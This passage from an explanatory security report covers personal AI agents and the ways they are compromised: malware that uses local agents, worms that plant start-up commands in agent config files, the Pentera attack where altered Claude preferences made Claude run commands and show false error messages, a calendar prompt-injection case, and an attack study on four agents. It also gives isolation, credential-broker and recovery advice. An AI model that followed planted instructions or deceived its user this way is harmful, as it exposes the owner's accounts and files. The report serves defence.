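In *The s1ngularity attack*, Winterford (2025), who runs threat research at Okta, is more worried and describes a local agent as a powerful discovery engine that can adapt to whatever computer it is on. That is plausible for a capable agent with a well-written request, but the data from this attack do not show it.

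Google's accounts differ on whether AI tools helped malware steal GitHub tokens. Google Cloud describes a company where intruders used a stolen GitHub token to gain full administrator rights over its cloud systems in less than 72 hours, and copied files and deleted production servers. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from Google's incident-response company Mandiant, reports that a local AI tool helped locate and steal GitHub and npm tokens. Wiz and Google Threat Intelligence Group say ordinary code took those tokens, while the AI tools looked for other secrets. Their version fits the published analyses of the code better. If they are right, the AI tool added nothing to that break-in, because the malware would have taken the same token from a computer without one.

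Mandiant still attributes the vast majority of breaches to ordinary human and system failures, and does not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches.

All of this evidence applies only partly to a personal agent. The victims were developers, and the data cover only machines with a working GitHub login. The AI tools date from August 2025. More importantly, the s1ngularity attacker asked them only to search the disk. An agent connected to mail, chat and file storage could search all of them with one request, but the attacker did not try this.

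### Effort and visibility

Attackers no longer need to find a language model on the victim's computer to use one. In June 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw a Russian government-backed group use malware called PromptSteal against Ukraine. PromptSteal queried a model on an outside service to get commands for collecting documents, then ran them. Tom's Hardware's *New AI-driven Windows malware feeds stolen data to Claude* covers malware that uses Claude to rank a victim's assets by value. The malware can switch to another model if one refuses, or skip the AI step.

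This means a local agent saves the attacker less effort, but using the victim's agent still has advantages. The victim pays for it, it already has access to the victim's accounts, and its traffic to the model company looks normal. Its memory files may also describe the owner's work, family and finances in a few pages, which an outside model would take longer to piece together.

Using an agent can make malware harder or easier to detect. Wiz suggests that an AI tool may help malware avoid detection, because a request in plain language looks different from known malicious code. But an agent that starts with its permission questions switched off is a warning sign, and Splunk's *Analytics Story* includes a rule for detecting this on Linux. Mandiant advises companies to learn how their AI tools normally behave and watch for unusual prompts. A company with a security team may catch malware sooner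 because the malware used the agent. The owner of a personal laptop probably has no such monitoring, and would have to notice a strange entry in the agent's transcripts.

### Start-up commands that outlast the malware

Attackers have made better use of coding agents to keep their access. *Your agents answer to Hades* (Fogel, 2026) describes a worm that was spreading in June 2026. With one stolen GitHub token, the worm adds settings files to every project the victim can change. When another developer opens such a project in Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor or the VS Code editor, a command in those files can start a program that steals credentials. Some of these commands run without a prompt and with all of the developer's privileges. The worm reached 73 of Microsoft's projects that month.

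Malware could always restart itself after a reboot, but security software checks the usual start-up locations. Phoenix Security's *Miasma. The Worm That Lives Inside Your AI Tools* describes an earlier worm from the same family, which uses Claude Code's start-up settings instead. The settings file remains if the developer reinstalls Claude Code, so the worm runs again in the next session. Tenable's *Your AI agent's config is now the payload* (2026) adds that these worms evade AI-based scanners.

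Agents account for only part of the spread. The worm uses the task settings of VS Code, an ordinary editor, in the same way, so some victims would have caught it without an AI tool. The stolen GitHub token would also let an attacker change the same projects directly. Agents give the worm more places to start from and let it reach developers who open a project with an agent but would not otherwise have run anything from it.

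OpenClaw's `AGENTS.md` is a similar hiding place. If malware adds a sentence to the file and then deletes itself, a virus scan will find no malicious program.

### From a stolen account to the owner's computer

In the cases above, the attacker's code was already running on the victim's computer. In *AI Double Agent*, a demonstration published in June 2026, Avraham and Spektor of the security-testing company Pentera started with access to a victim's email but not to their computer.

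1. They used the mailbox to log in to the victim's Claude account, for example through a login link sent by email.
2. In the account's settings they changed the personal preferences, a text that tells Claude how to behave in every conversation. Claude copies this text to all of the user's devices.
3. The victim opened Claude Desktop and asked an ordinary question. Following the altered preferences, Claude checked whether it had an extension that could run commands on the computer.
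4. If it did, Claude ran the researchers' command while answering the question. If not, Claude showed a false error message and told the victim to install such an extension.
5. After that, Claude fetched new commands from the researchers' server each time the victim used it.

Without an agent, a thief with access to the same mailbox could read mail, reset passwords and impersonate the victim. To run a program on the victim's computer, the thief would have needed a separate attack, such as persuading the victim to open a malicious file. The agent therefore accounted for almost all of the thief's control of the computer and access to the server keys, cloud credentials and browser sessions on it.

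The attack works only if the victim uses Claude's desktop app and either already has a suitable extension or installs one when told to. The researchers don't describe the extension's approval settings, and an approval prompt before each command might have stopped the attack or at least alerted the victim. They argue that Cowork, a Claude feature released after their tests, makes the attack easier because it removes the need to find or install an extension.

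Pentera reported the problem in November 2025. Anthropic replied that this was "expected functionality rather than a security vulnerability", because preferences, skills and connectors can run code through Claude Desktop by design. It also said it was already planning improvements similar to those Pentera recommended.

Anthropic's reply resembles the compromised-device rule but excludes more attackers. Microsoft and Chromium exclude attackers who can already run programs as the user. The thief in Pentera's demonstration could not, and gained that ability through Claude. Anthropic can reasonably say that protecting the mailbox is not its job, but it could still require confirmation on each computer before Claude follows changed preferences there.

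Thieves already use stolen session cookies to take over Claude accounts, as *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users' expense* (Arntz, 2026) also reports. No one has reported such a thief altering the preferences the way Pentera did. If a thief did, an infection on a home computer could spread through the account to a work laptop, or return to the home computer after the owner had cleaned it.

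On the example laptop, the owner's chat account carries a comparable risk because OpenClaw accepts commands from it. An attack that uses a planted instruction file can start with even less access. Forever Security found an example of this, an `AGENTS.md` file in a Downloads folder. *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* (Fadilpašić, 2026) also covers it.

### What would settle the disagreement

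The evidence indicates that an agent adds little once malware has full and lasting control of the owner's account. In s1ngularity, ordinary code did nearly all the damage, and most of the account and file rows in the laptop table are near zero. But an agent can turn limited or brief access into broad access, as Pentera showed with a mailbox.

These conclusions are compatible because they start from different positions. They leave open the cases in between, especially an infostealer that runs for a few minutes and then deletes itself. It has the owner's full privileges but little time to use them. Supporters of the compromised-device rule would count the computer as lost, while the second conclusion suggests that removing the agent's tokens beforehand would have prevented much of the damage.

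A controlled experiment could measure this. Researchers would set up pairs of identical computers, one with a personal agent and one without, and log both in to the same test accounts in the browser. A professional attack team would then get the same foothold on each computer for one minute, one hour or one week. For each attempt the researchers would record:

- which accounts the team reached;
- how long its access lasted after a standard clean-up;
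- how many hours of work it needed;
- whether security software or the user noticed;
- which protected functions, such as the microphone, it could use.

If agents add little, attackers should get similar results on the computers with and without an agent, however long they have. If agents mainly help brief attacks, the gap should be wide after one minute and narrow after a week, when the team on the computer without an agent has had time to log passwords. The experiment should also vary how well the browser protects its cookies, and include owners who never log in to their mail on the laptop. Otherwise the researchers could get almost any answer by choosing the setup.

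Stolen data could provide an easier check. For each infected computer, an analyst would list the accounts exposed by the browser and those exposed by the agent's files, then count the accounts that only the agent's files exposed. Okta's count of tokens in one criminal dump and Gen Digital's detection figures do not include this comparison. If the agent's files rarely expose additional accounts, owners should put most of their effort into protecting the browser. If they often expose an additional work account or mailbox, owners have good reason to isolate the agent and limit its tokens, even though neither step would protect a computer that malware fully controls.

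## Separating the agent from the rest of the computer

Isolation means running the agent in an environment where it has only part of its owner's access. This can protect the computer from an agent that follows a stranger's instructions, and the agent's tokens from malware on the computer, though many setups do only one of these.

Suppose the owner of the example laptop runs OpenClaw in a container that can open only one shared folder. An instruction hidden in an email can no longer make the agent read the tax folder. But the container's files are on the laptop's disk, and someone who can start the container can usually open them, so malware running as the owner can still copy the token database.

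### Six places to run the agent

The setup times below are rough estimates for someone comfortable installing software. The last column lists the attacker positions the separation itself can block.

| Place | Setup cost | Lost convenience | Positions it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's account | None | None | None |
| A second account without administrator rights | An hour or two | The owner must put files in a shared folder | Same-user malware that copies files |
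| A container | An evening | As above, and the agent can't use desktop programs | Person or loudspeaker nearby |
| A virtual machine | An evening, and several gigabytes of memory | As above, and the laptop runs more slowly | Person or loudspeaker nearby; website, if the owner forwards no port |
| A spare computer | The computer, an evening, and regular updates | The owner must send or sync files | Website; person or loudspeaker nearby; same-user malware that copies files |
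| A provider's remote machine | A subscription and a few minutes | Local files need a connection to the laptop, and the provider processes them | Website that attacks a local gateway; person or loudspeaker nearby; same-user malware that copies files |

The entries for nearby sound assume that the agent has no microphone. None of the six places stops an attacker who sends a malicious email or steals an account from which the agent takes orders. Every place except the owner's account limits what those attackers can reach on the laptop, but they can still misuse the agent's mail and other connections. If the owner controls the agent from a page in the everyday browser, another browser extension can still forge commands.

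Running the agent under a second user account is the easiest way to give each account's files some protection from programs in the other. The operating system enforces this separation only if the folder permissions exclude other users. Both accounts also share the loopback address, so a website open in the owner's browser can still try to contact the gateway.

A virtual machine (VM) runs a complete second operating system on simulated hardware. This is a stronger barrier against a hijacked agent than a container, which shares the laptop's operating system. But the VM's disk is normally a file that belongs to the account that created it. If that is the owner's everyday account, malware running there can copy the whole disk, including the tokens stored on it. Creating the VM under a second account prevents this.

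Running the agent on a spare computer keeps the tokens off the laptop, as long as the agent has no way to access the laptop, such as a stored login key. An SSH tunnel to the spare computer also makes that computer's gateway reachable at the laptop's loopback address while the tunnel is open.

### What a provider's machine isolates

Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* describes one of the two designs that Claude Cowork, an agent for office tasks, has used. In this design, only shell commands and code that Claude wrote ran in a VM on the user's computer. The agent's main program, file access and local MCP servers ran outside the VM. The VM hid the agent's commands from the computer's security software, so companies that relied on that software could not monitor them.

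On 6 October 2026, Anthropic moved new tasks on its individual plans to its own servers. Each session gets a temporary machine that cannot reach the user's home network, and Anthropic removes the machine when the session ends. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, this limits where Claude's code runs, but not what Claude can read or do through the access the user has granted.

Much of that access still depends on the laptop. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* lists local files, local MCP servers, browser use and screen control as features that need the desktop app to be open. File access covers only the folders the user has connected, but screen control can change files elsewhere through any app the user has approved. Cowork's usual request for permission before deleting a file does not apply to changes made through screen control.

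After the move, tokens that Anthropic holds are no longer on the laptop for malware to steal, but the session cookie for the Claude account still is. A thief who takes the cookie may be able to order Claude to use the services those tokens give access to.

### Sixteen attacks on four agents

Pirch and colleagues treated the language model as an untrusted user of an operating system, and the runtime as the part that must enforce the rules. They tested OpenClaw and three alternatives:

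- IronClaw, which runs many of its tools in small sandboxes
- Nanobot, which has a deliberately short program
- NemoClaw, chip maker Nvidia's wrapper, which puts the whole of OpenClaw in a restricted container

The researchers installed each agent on its own virtual machine and restored a clean copy before each test. Monitoring software in the operating system recorded file changes and network connections, so the researchers did not have to rely on the agent's account of its actions. They tried each attack up to three times and counted it as successful if it worked once.

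Eleven of the 16 attacks came from someone whom the agent already accepted as a chat contact. The other five used a malicious skill. Where an agent lacked the feature under attack, the researchers left that test out. The table gives successful attacks out of those that applied:

| Aim of the attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run injected or downloaded commands | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
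| Cross between users, skills or memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Reach protected files, settings or secrets | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Send messages or fetch web pages | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Alter logs or evade an audit | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

Sandboxing made the clearest difference. In one test, the researchers put a secret in a file in the user's home folder and asked the agent to send it over chat. In another, they put the secret in an environment variable. Both attacks worked only on OpenClaw, which ran without a sandbox by default. Small gaps still mattered, since an attacker could change IronClaw's settings and read NemoClaw's standing instructions.

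Nanobot did about as well as IronClaw, although security is IronClaw's main selling point. The researchers had switched on Nanobot's optional Linux sandbox, as its documentation recommends, so the result reflects that setting as much as Nanobot's short code.

All four agents sent unsolicited messages to outsiders when asked to. A sandbox cannot prevent this if the agent is supposed to have the chat connection.

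The main tests used one open model, Qwen3.5. When the researchers repeated them on OpenClaw with GPT-5.5, only five of the 16 attacks worked. They conclude that the choice of model makes little difference to many of the attacks, but their IronClaw results fit that conclusion better than the OpenClaw result does. However, they did not reword the failed requests for GPT-5.5, as an attacker would. A model's refusal is useful, but it doesn't show that the runtime would have blocked the action.

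The study covers OpenClaw as it was in April, before version 2.0. It leaves out attackers who already have access to the computer, so it does not cover protecting tokens from malware.

### Windows, macOS and Android

Windows has the most features made for agents. In October 2025 Microsoft announced the *agent workspace*, a separate desktop for an agent. Microsoft's own agent feature, Copilot Actions, runs there under a separate agent account, according to the company's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025). Microsoft says it will defend the workspace's boundaries under its usual security policy, so it should treat a way out of the workspace as a flaw to fix.

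Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* describes the preview as a separate Windows session that uses fewer resources than a full VM. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI ask consent to access personal files* (2025) reports that, with the user's consent, an agent can still reach the Desktop, Documents, Downloads, Music, Pictures and Videos folders. That access would expose a tax folder inside Documents, for example.

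Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) limit other companies' agents in a similar way. The developer lists the files and network addresses an agent needs, and Windows blocks the rest. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced MXC as an early preview in June, and *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reported its general release in October.

Microsoft gives the example of an agent that updates a website. The agent may edit the site's files and read the server's settings, but Windows blocks it from changing those settings, even if it decides that would be quicker. The agent also cannot give itself more access by rewriting the policy that sets these limits. OpenClaw's gateway lacked this protection at the time of CVE-2026-25253.

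Petri's *How Microsoft Execution Containers Define Boundaries for AI Agents* reports that Microsoft helped build a Windows app for OpenClaw that uses these containers. An owner should still check which folders the app's policy allows, since a policy that includes the whole home folder does little to separate the agent from the owner's files.

MXC's main purpose is to contain the agent. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes one arrangement in which the agent runs in the user's session and only its tool calls and code run in containers. Malware running as the same user could still reach any tokens the agent keeps in that session. For companies, Microsoft also offers Windows 365 for Agents, which puts the agent on a separate cloud PC.

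macOS offers a framework for running VMs, which Cowork's local design used, and an App Sandbox that restricts an app to its own files and any others the user selects. Recent versions also ask the user before one app opens another sandboxed app's private data. That protection does not extend to an ordinary folder in the home directory, which is where OpenClaw keeps its tokens. A Mac owner who wants to protect that folder from malware needs a second account or another computer.

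By default, Android runs each app under its own user ID with private storage, so a malicious app normally cannot read an agent app's tokens. The main exception to this separation is the accessibility permission, which exists to help people with disabilities. An app with this permission can read the screen and press buttons in other apps, including an agent's "Allow" button. An agent that operates other apps may need the same permission, and anyone who hijacks the agent can then use it.

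### Keeping tokens out of the agent's reach

An isolated agent still needs access to mail, but it does not need to hold the mail token. A *credential broker* is a separate program that stores the token and adds it to the agent's requests after the agent sends them. It works best where neither the agent nor the owner's everyday account can read the token, such as in another account or on another computer.

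Suppose the owner asks the agent to find the plumber's invoice:

1. The runtime gives the broker a description of the task. The broker issues a *ticket* that permits the agent to search and read mail for ten minutes.
2. The agent asks the broker to search for messages from the plumber. The request contains the ticket but no mail token.
3. The broker checks that the ticket is still valid and covers searching. It would refuse a request to send or delete.
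4. The broker attaches the access token and sends the request to the mail provider. The provider's address is in the broker's own settings, so the agent cannot redirect the token to another server.
5. The provider returns the messages. The broker removes anything that contains a credential, records the request and passes the rest to the agent.
6. The agent saves the invoice, and the ticket expires.

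Hidden instructions in the invoice may still take over the agent. The attacker could then make it read other mail for the rest of the ten minutes, but could not take the token and use it next week. A narrower ticket that permits only messages from the plumber would also protect the other mail.

The broker also has to distinguish real tasks from invented ones. If the agent's model can write its own task description, an attacker can make it request a broader ticket. The owner's original command or a fixed rule should therefore determine the permissions. Malware that controls the agent's account could still steal a ticket and use it until it expires. The broker itself is an attractive target because it holds every token.

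Some products already provide part of this separation. Pirch and colleagues found that NemoClaw stores credentials where the agent cannot read them directly. In October 2026, 1Password announced a product that it says gives personal agents access without giving them the user's passwords.

One managed business version of Claude Desktop can run a helper program that supplies short-lived credentials for an MCP server. By default, the app treats them as valid for five minutes. Their short lifetime limits how long a stolen copy works, but the app still receives them. According to Anthropic's *MCP, plugins, skills, and hooks*, on Windows and Linux the same product uses an unencrypted file to store logins for servers that come with plugins.

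Task permissions are still crude in most agents. IronClaw has only four broad permissions. Pirch and colleagues suggest that each skill should declare the permissions it needs, as phone apps do, and that the runtime should check them at every tool call.

### Approval on a second device

If the ticket does not cover an action, the broker can request approval through the owner's phone. Suppose the agent tries to forward the invoice to the accountant. The broker holds the request and sends the phone the recipient's address, the text and the attachment's name. The owner checks these details and approves with a fingerprint, and the phone signs that exact request with a key that never leaves the phone. The broker verifies the signature and sends the email.

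Malware on the laptop cannot press a button on the phone, so approval by phone works where an approval window on the laptop may fail. It also helps against a thief who has access to the owner's chat account, provided the approval uses a separate app, because the thief could approve a request in the chat by replying "yes".

The phone shows the action the broker is about to take but not the reason for it. Malware could wait until the owner expects a request and then submit a similar one with a different recipient, so the owner has to check the recipient's address before approving. The agent must also have no control over the phone on which the owner approves its actions.

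### Who is responsible for the boundary

The best-known argument about isolation began with a test of Claude Desktop's extensions, which are MCP servers that users install with one click and that run on their computers. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, published on 9 February 2026, describes how researchers created a Google Calendar event containing instructions to download and run a program, then asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it". Claude passed the instructions to an extension that could run commands, and the program ran.

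LayerX rated the flaw 10 out of 10 and said it affected 50 extensions. Its description of the attack as "zero-click" is slightly overstated, because the user had to ask Claude about the calendar. So is its claim that the extensions have full system privileges. An extension normally has the user's privileges, not an administrator's, but that is still enough to read the user's files and stored credentials.

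Anthropic replied that the flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions "falls outside our current threat model". Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports the company's argument that the victim must have chosen to install these tools and allowed them to run without prompts. Anthropic advises users to treat them with the same caution as any other software.

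LayerX says text from a calendar should never reach a program that runs commands unless the user has agreed at least once. In CSO Online's *Anthropic's DXT poses critical RCE vulnerability by running with full system privileges* (2026), LayerX researcher Roy Paz said that Copilot, Comet and OpenAI's Atlas browser asked before going beyond the user's request. He wants AI companies to state which layers of security they are responsible for and which they leave to customers.

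Outside experts disagreed. Roy Ben Alta, who runs the AI company Oakie.ai, said that chaining actions is the whole purpose of an agent, so companies should control which extensions they deploy. Rock Lambros of the security firm RockCyber pointed out that Anthropic had already built a sandbox for Claude Code and then released the extensions without one.

Anthropic's argument is reasonable for a developer who installs a command runner and knows what it does, but weaker for someone who connects a calendar and adds a useful extension three months later. Each permission seems sensible by itself, and neither permission screen warns about the combination. The runtime is better placed to detect when outside text is about to become a command, and asking the user at that point would still let agents chain other actions.

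Anthropic has since added controls, but local extensions still run with the user's permissions. In Cowork's "Automatically approve" mode, Claude reviews actions before they run, but not connector tools that the user has set to "Always allow", unless the connector labels them as destructive. A similar chain of tools might therefore still run without review.

Companies can switch extensions off or restrict them to an approved list, but Anthropic warns that the list does not detect changes to an extension's files after installation. Anthropic also tells Cowork users in its safety guide that they remain responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf. It took a similar position in a later dispute with the security company OX Security over MCP, calling the disputed behaviour "expected" and declining to change the protocol, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol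 includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*.

OpenClaw states more openly that it assumes each gateway serves one trusted operator, or a team whose members trust each other. People who do not trust each other need separate gateways, ideally under separate accounts or on separate computers. So OpenClaw does not promise to prevent one chat user from reading or changing another's data, as happened in some of Pirch and colleagues' attacks.

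This assumption matters even to someone who lives alone. An owner might create a second agent with fewer tools to read strangers' mail. By default, an unsandboxed agent can read and message the sessions of every other agent on the same gateway, so the mail agent could pass a malicious instruction to the first agent. OpenClaw also describes its approval prompts as guardrails, and recommends sandboxing and separate hosts where a strong boundary is needed.

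### A choice for the example laptop

A second user account is the best starting point for the example laptop. The owner creates one without administrator rights, installs OpenClaw there, and moves over the model key and every connection except the code host. The owner then deletes the old `.openclaw` folder, which still contains the tokens. The agent gets its own browser profile, no microphone access, and one shared folder for invoices and other files it needs.

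Within that account, the owner sets OpenClaw to run shell commands in a container that can access only the workspace and the shared folder. The second account keeps out malware running as the owner, but without the container, a hijacked agent could still use a shell command to read its own token database or change its own settings.

The owner also has to change how commands reach the agent. If the everyday browser stores the gateway token, or is logged in to the chat account that OpenClaw accepts commands from, malware there can send the agent commands without opening the agent's files. Sending commands from a chat account that is logged in only on the owner's phone is safer.

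When moving the agent, the owner should disconnect the code host or do the work that needs it on a computer the employer manages. A spare computer would suit an owner who can't give up such a connection or who often installs unfamiliar software on the laptop.

### Testing the separation

The planted secrets in Pirch and colleagues' study also make a good home test. The owner uses made-up secrets and tries to reach them from both sides:

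1. Put a text file containing an invented password in the owner's Documents folder. From a shell inside the agent's container, try to open it, then try again from the agent's account outside the container. Both attempts should fail.
2. Put a second invented password in the agent's `.openclaw` folder. From the owner's everyday account, try to open it without entering an administrator password. This should fail too.
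3. From inside the container, try to read the token database and change `openclaw.json`. The container should refuse both.
4. Add an invented secret to the environment of the agent's account, restart the gateway, and list the environment variables inside the container. The secret should not appear.
5. Ask the agent over chat to find each secret and send it back. This checks whether one of its other tools, such as its file reader, can get around the container.

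The direct attempts matter more than the chat request, because the model may refuse the request even if the barrier doesn't work. If a request would succeed one time in five, three attempts would all fail 51% of the time (0.8³), and the owner would wrongly conclude that the barrier works. A file permission gives the same result every time until someone changes it, so the owner should repeat the tests after each OpenClaw update and whenever the agent gets a new folder or tool.

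## Cleaning up after an infection

In late August 2026, Anthropic told some Claude users by email that it had signed them out and deleted their saved payment cards. General-purpose infostealers had copied login sessions from their computers, and someone was using those sessions to spend the victims' paid usage. *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (Zorz, 2026) lists the malware Anthropic named: Vidar, Lumma, StealC, RedLine and Acreed on Windows, and Atomic Stealer on a few Macs. One victim traced the infection to a pirated game.

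The misuse may have come long after the theft. Paganini (2026), in *Infostealers Are Hijacking Claude Sessions and Draining Subscriptions*, quotes Anthropic's warning that the malware may have been on a victim's computer "for some time". A thief had only now begun picking the Claude sessions out of the stolen data. Stolen tokens can still work after a delay. In Okta's sample, 1,843 JWTs and encrypted login tokens had not expired when criminals released it. According to Anthropic's *How do I log out of all active sessions?*, a session on the Claude website lasts 28 days, and any action there renews it.

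The thief could also spend more than the price of the monthly plan. Arntz explains that subscribers can prepay for extra usage and switch on auto-reload, which buys more whenever the balance runs low. Anthropic refunded the charges it identified as unauthorised, and deleting the cards prevented further charges.

Signing the victims out did not remove the malware, which could copy the new cookie when they signed back in. Anthropic warned that it might sign them out again if the misuse continued.

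### Signs of misuse

Anthropic told victims that if their usage limit "refilled and then drained" while they weren't using Claude, the thief was probably responsible. This sign is useful but can have other causes, as can most signs an owner might notice.

| Sign | What it suggests | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Usage drains while the owner is away | Something else is using the account | Theft, because a scheduled task, another device or a metering fault can look the same |
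| An unknown device in the login history | Someone else has used the account | How they got in |
| A purchase the owner did not make | Someone has used the account or the card | That the laptop is infected |
| A connection drops without explanation | The provider may have seen two copies of a refresh token | Theft, because tokens also expire |
| An unfamiliar command in the agent's transcripts | Someone may have given the agent orders | Who sent it |
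| A changed memory file | Something has written to it | An attack, because the agent also updates its own memory |
| A clean malware scan | The scanner found nothing it recognised | That nobody stole anything |

The last row matters because many infostealers remove themselves after taking the data, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre. A login history with no strange devices is only slightly more reassuring, because buyers of stolen sessions can use a proxy near the victim.

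Aident AI's *Claude for Chrome Still Logged In After Logout?* suggests a test for whether something is still draining the account's usage. The owner stops every program and scheduled task that uses the account, records the usage meter's reading at the next reset, and checks it again later. On the example laptop, the owner must also stop OpenClaw's gateway, because its periodic checks use the model even when nobody is at the computer. If the meter still rises, the provider's records may show which session is responsible. If it doesn't, a thief may still have copied old conversations and then stopped using the account.

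Several records together can make a much stronger case than one. In April 2026 someone bought three Claude gift subscriptions worth $341.12 through one user's account within two minutes. The victim, cyborghound, reports in *Session Hijacked, Bank Account Drained* that a record showed the Mac's lid was shut at the time. Google's security log for that day also showed a Windows session, though cyborghound has never owned a Windows computer. The lid record alone is weak evidence, because a Mac can run programs while closed. The Windows session is better evidence of an intruder in the Google account, but it doesn't show who made the purchases or how the thief got in.

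Zorz expects criminals to imitate Anthropic's warning email, so it is safer to open the service's website directly than to follow a link in the email.

### The recovery order

1. Disconnect the laptop from the network. The malware then cannot send out new data, and nobody can give the agent orders remotely. Marinho (2026), in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet*, advises leaving the computer switched on, because its memory may contain evidence.
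2. Continue on a clean device. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) warns against typing passwords on an infected computer because some malware records keystrokes. A phone is a reasonable choice, since Anthropic found no sign that phones or tablets were involved in the Claude thefts.
3. End all sessions and disconnect the agent from each service, then change the passwords. Mail comes first because a thief who can read it can reset other passwords. A quick screenshot of the session list preserves evidence that may disappear after signing out.
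4. Replace API keys and MCP credentials, and cancel the old ones. Creating a new key does not necessarily stop the old key from working.
5. Review account activity. This works best after revocation, when the thief can no longer undo the owner's changes. The owner should look for mail-forwarding rules, unfamiliar recovery addresses, new API keys and altered agent preferences, any of which could outlast the stolen token.
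6. Erase the laptop and reinstall the operating system. Marinho recommends rebuilding any computer where malicious code is known to have run, because a list of known traces may be incomplete.
7. Inspect the agent's memory, skills and instruction files before restoring them, since reinstalling the system does not clean a backup.
8. Reconnect services with narrower scopes, so that another theft would expose less. Arntz recommends adding the payment card back only after the clean-up.

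Published advice differs on whether to clean the computer or revoke the sessions first. Anthropic and Arntz put cleaning first, which makes sense for someone who will log back in on the same computer. Rubín recommends revoking sessions and replacing keys from a clean device. Rubín's advice is better for an owner who has a clean device, because a thief can keep using the stolen sessions during the clean-up.

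OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* begins with stopping the gateway, closing outside access and replacing the gateway's token. Those steps suit a compromised gateway or chat account. But any malware still on the laptop can read the new token from the same file as the old one.

### Malware that reacts to revocation

Disconnecting first also protects against a rarer kind of malware, which deletes files when a stolen token is revoked. *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine*, by the software company Infinum, describes Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm from May 2026 that checked every minute for a day whether a stolen GitHub token still worked. If the victim revoked the token, the worm would delete everything in the home folder. Infinum told its engineers not to revoke anything until it had checked their computers, and it found no infections.

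That August, Marinho warned of a similar trap in another worm, although the attacker could choose what this trap did. Unit 42 found the trap's installer in its sample of the worm, but nothing in the program ran the installer, so the trap may never have been active in that version.

In either case, a disconnected computer cannot detect that a token has stopped working. The danger returns if the owner revokes the token and then reconnects the computer before erasing it.

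### Tokens that survive a sign-out

Logging out of all devices may not end every session. According to Anthropic's help page, it covers browsers, phones and desktop apps, but Claude Code's tokens have a separate page in the settings. This could explain why cyborghound believes that these tokens survive the log-out. Aident AI also cites reports that the Claude in Chrome extension stayed signed in after logging out of all devices. Removing the extension would not cancel a copy of its token.

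Logging in through Google causes similar confusion. In *Google Account session persists even after revoking all active sessions*, a user reported that the Cursor editor kept working after they ended every Google session. In *Unable to Remotely Sign Out All Antigravity Sessions*, another user reported changing their Google password and withdrawing access for Antigravity, Google's coding tool, but finding no way to end its existing sessions. These are single reports, but there is a simple explanation. Google confirms who the user is at login, and the app may then issue its own session. The owner therefore has to end sessions at each service, and ask its support team if there is no button for it.

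### A timeline for the example laptop

Suppose the owner installed malware on Sunday and it is still running. The agent runs under the owner's everyday account. On Wednesday morning the owner finds that the language model key reached its spending cap overnight.

| Time | Step | What remains usable if the owner skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, 9:00 | Turn off the laptop's Wi-Fi | Every new password and cookie on the laptop |
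| 9:10 | Secure the mail account from the phone | Password-reset links for other accounts |
| 9:30 | End sessions at the other services, disconnect the agent, and ask the employer to cancel the code host tokens | Refresh tokens, for weeks or months, even after the owner erases the laptop |
| 10:15 | Cancel the language model key | The key, up to its spending cap each month |
| 10:30 | Review account activity | A forwarding rule that sends the thief new mail without any token |
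| 14:00 | Copy needed files to an external drive, then erase the laptop | The malware, which can collect the next login |
| 18:00 | Inspect the agent's files and install OpenClaw under a second account | Any instructions the attacker left in those files |
| Thursday | Reconnect services with narrower scopes | The same broad access, if anyone steals the new tokens |

If the owner starts by changing the mail password from the infected laptop, the provider may end the old sessions, which makes the thief's copied cookie useless. But the malware can record the new password as the owner types it, then copy the new cookie after the login. The thief would then still have access to an account the owner believes is safe.

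Reconnecting accounts too early causes a similar problem. If the owner restores the agent's files and reconnects its mail on Wednesday evening without reading the files first, the agent could use a working mail token to carry out any instruction planted in them.

### Whether restored files can bring an attacker back

The strongest evidence comes from worms that target developers. The May worm added start-up commands for Claude Code and VS Code to the victim's projects, and VentureBeat reports that they remained after the victim removed the infected package. According to the blog Hive Security, the worm also saved them to every branch of a project, so a developer who cleaned the computer and downloaded the project again would bring the infection back. Marinho adds that opening the folder was enough to trigger the August worm, so a security engineer investigating the attack could set it off.

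That worm's Claude Code command did not work as intended, at least in Unit 42's sample, because it pointed to a file that the worm had never put in place. The VS Code command did reach the malicious program, so the infection could have returned through the editor.

There is much less evidence about skills. The CyberSec Guru's *Claude-Provided Malware Link Leads to Hack* relays one user's account of wiping an infected laptop and then finding a malicious `SKILL.md` among the files to restore. The file resembled the user's writing-style guide but contained instructions to download the malware again and steal credentials. Nobody has independently confirmed the account, and it does not describe a second infection. If accurate, it shows that a planted file can survive a reinstall, but it does not show that an agent acted on the file.

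An infection could therefore plausibly return through a personal agent's memory or skills, but this is unconfirmed. In experiments, altered files made OpenClaw take harmful actions. OpenClaw also treats anyone who can modify its folder as trusted, so it would not reject a backup containing altered files. Checking the files takes an evening at most, much less time than repeating the whole recovery.

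A backup from before the infection is the safest source, if the owner knows when the infection began. Otherwise, each kind of file needs different treatment:

- Leave out the old token databases and `openclaw.json`. The configuration file could bring back the stolen gateway token, or settings that an attacker loosened to let more people message the agent.
- Compare `AGENTS.md` and `SOUL.md` with approved copies, or write them again. Read every line of `MEMORY.md`.
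- Download skills again from a trusted source. A scanner's approval is not enough. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) describes two openly malicious skills that passed automated audits, one of which kept its real instructions in a Word document.
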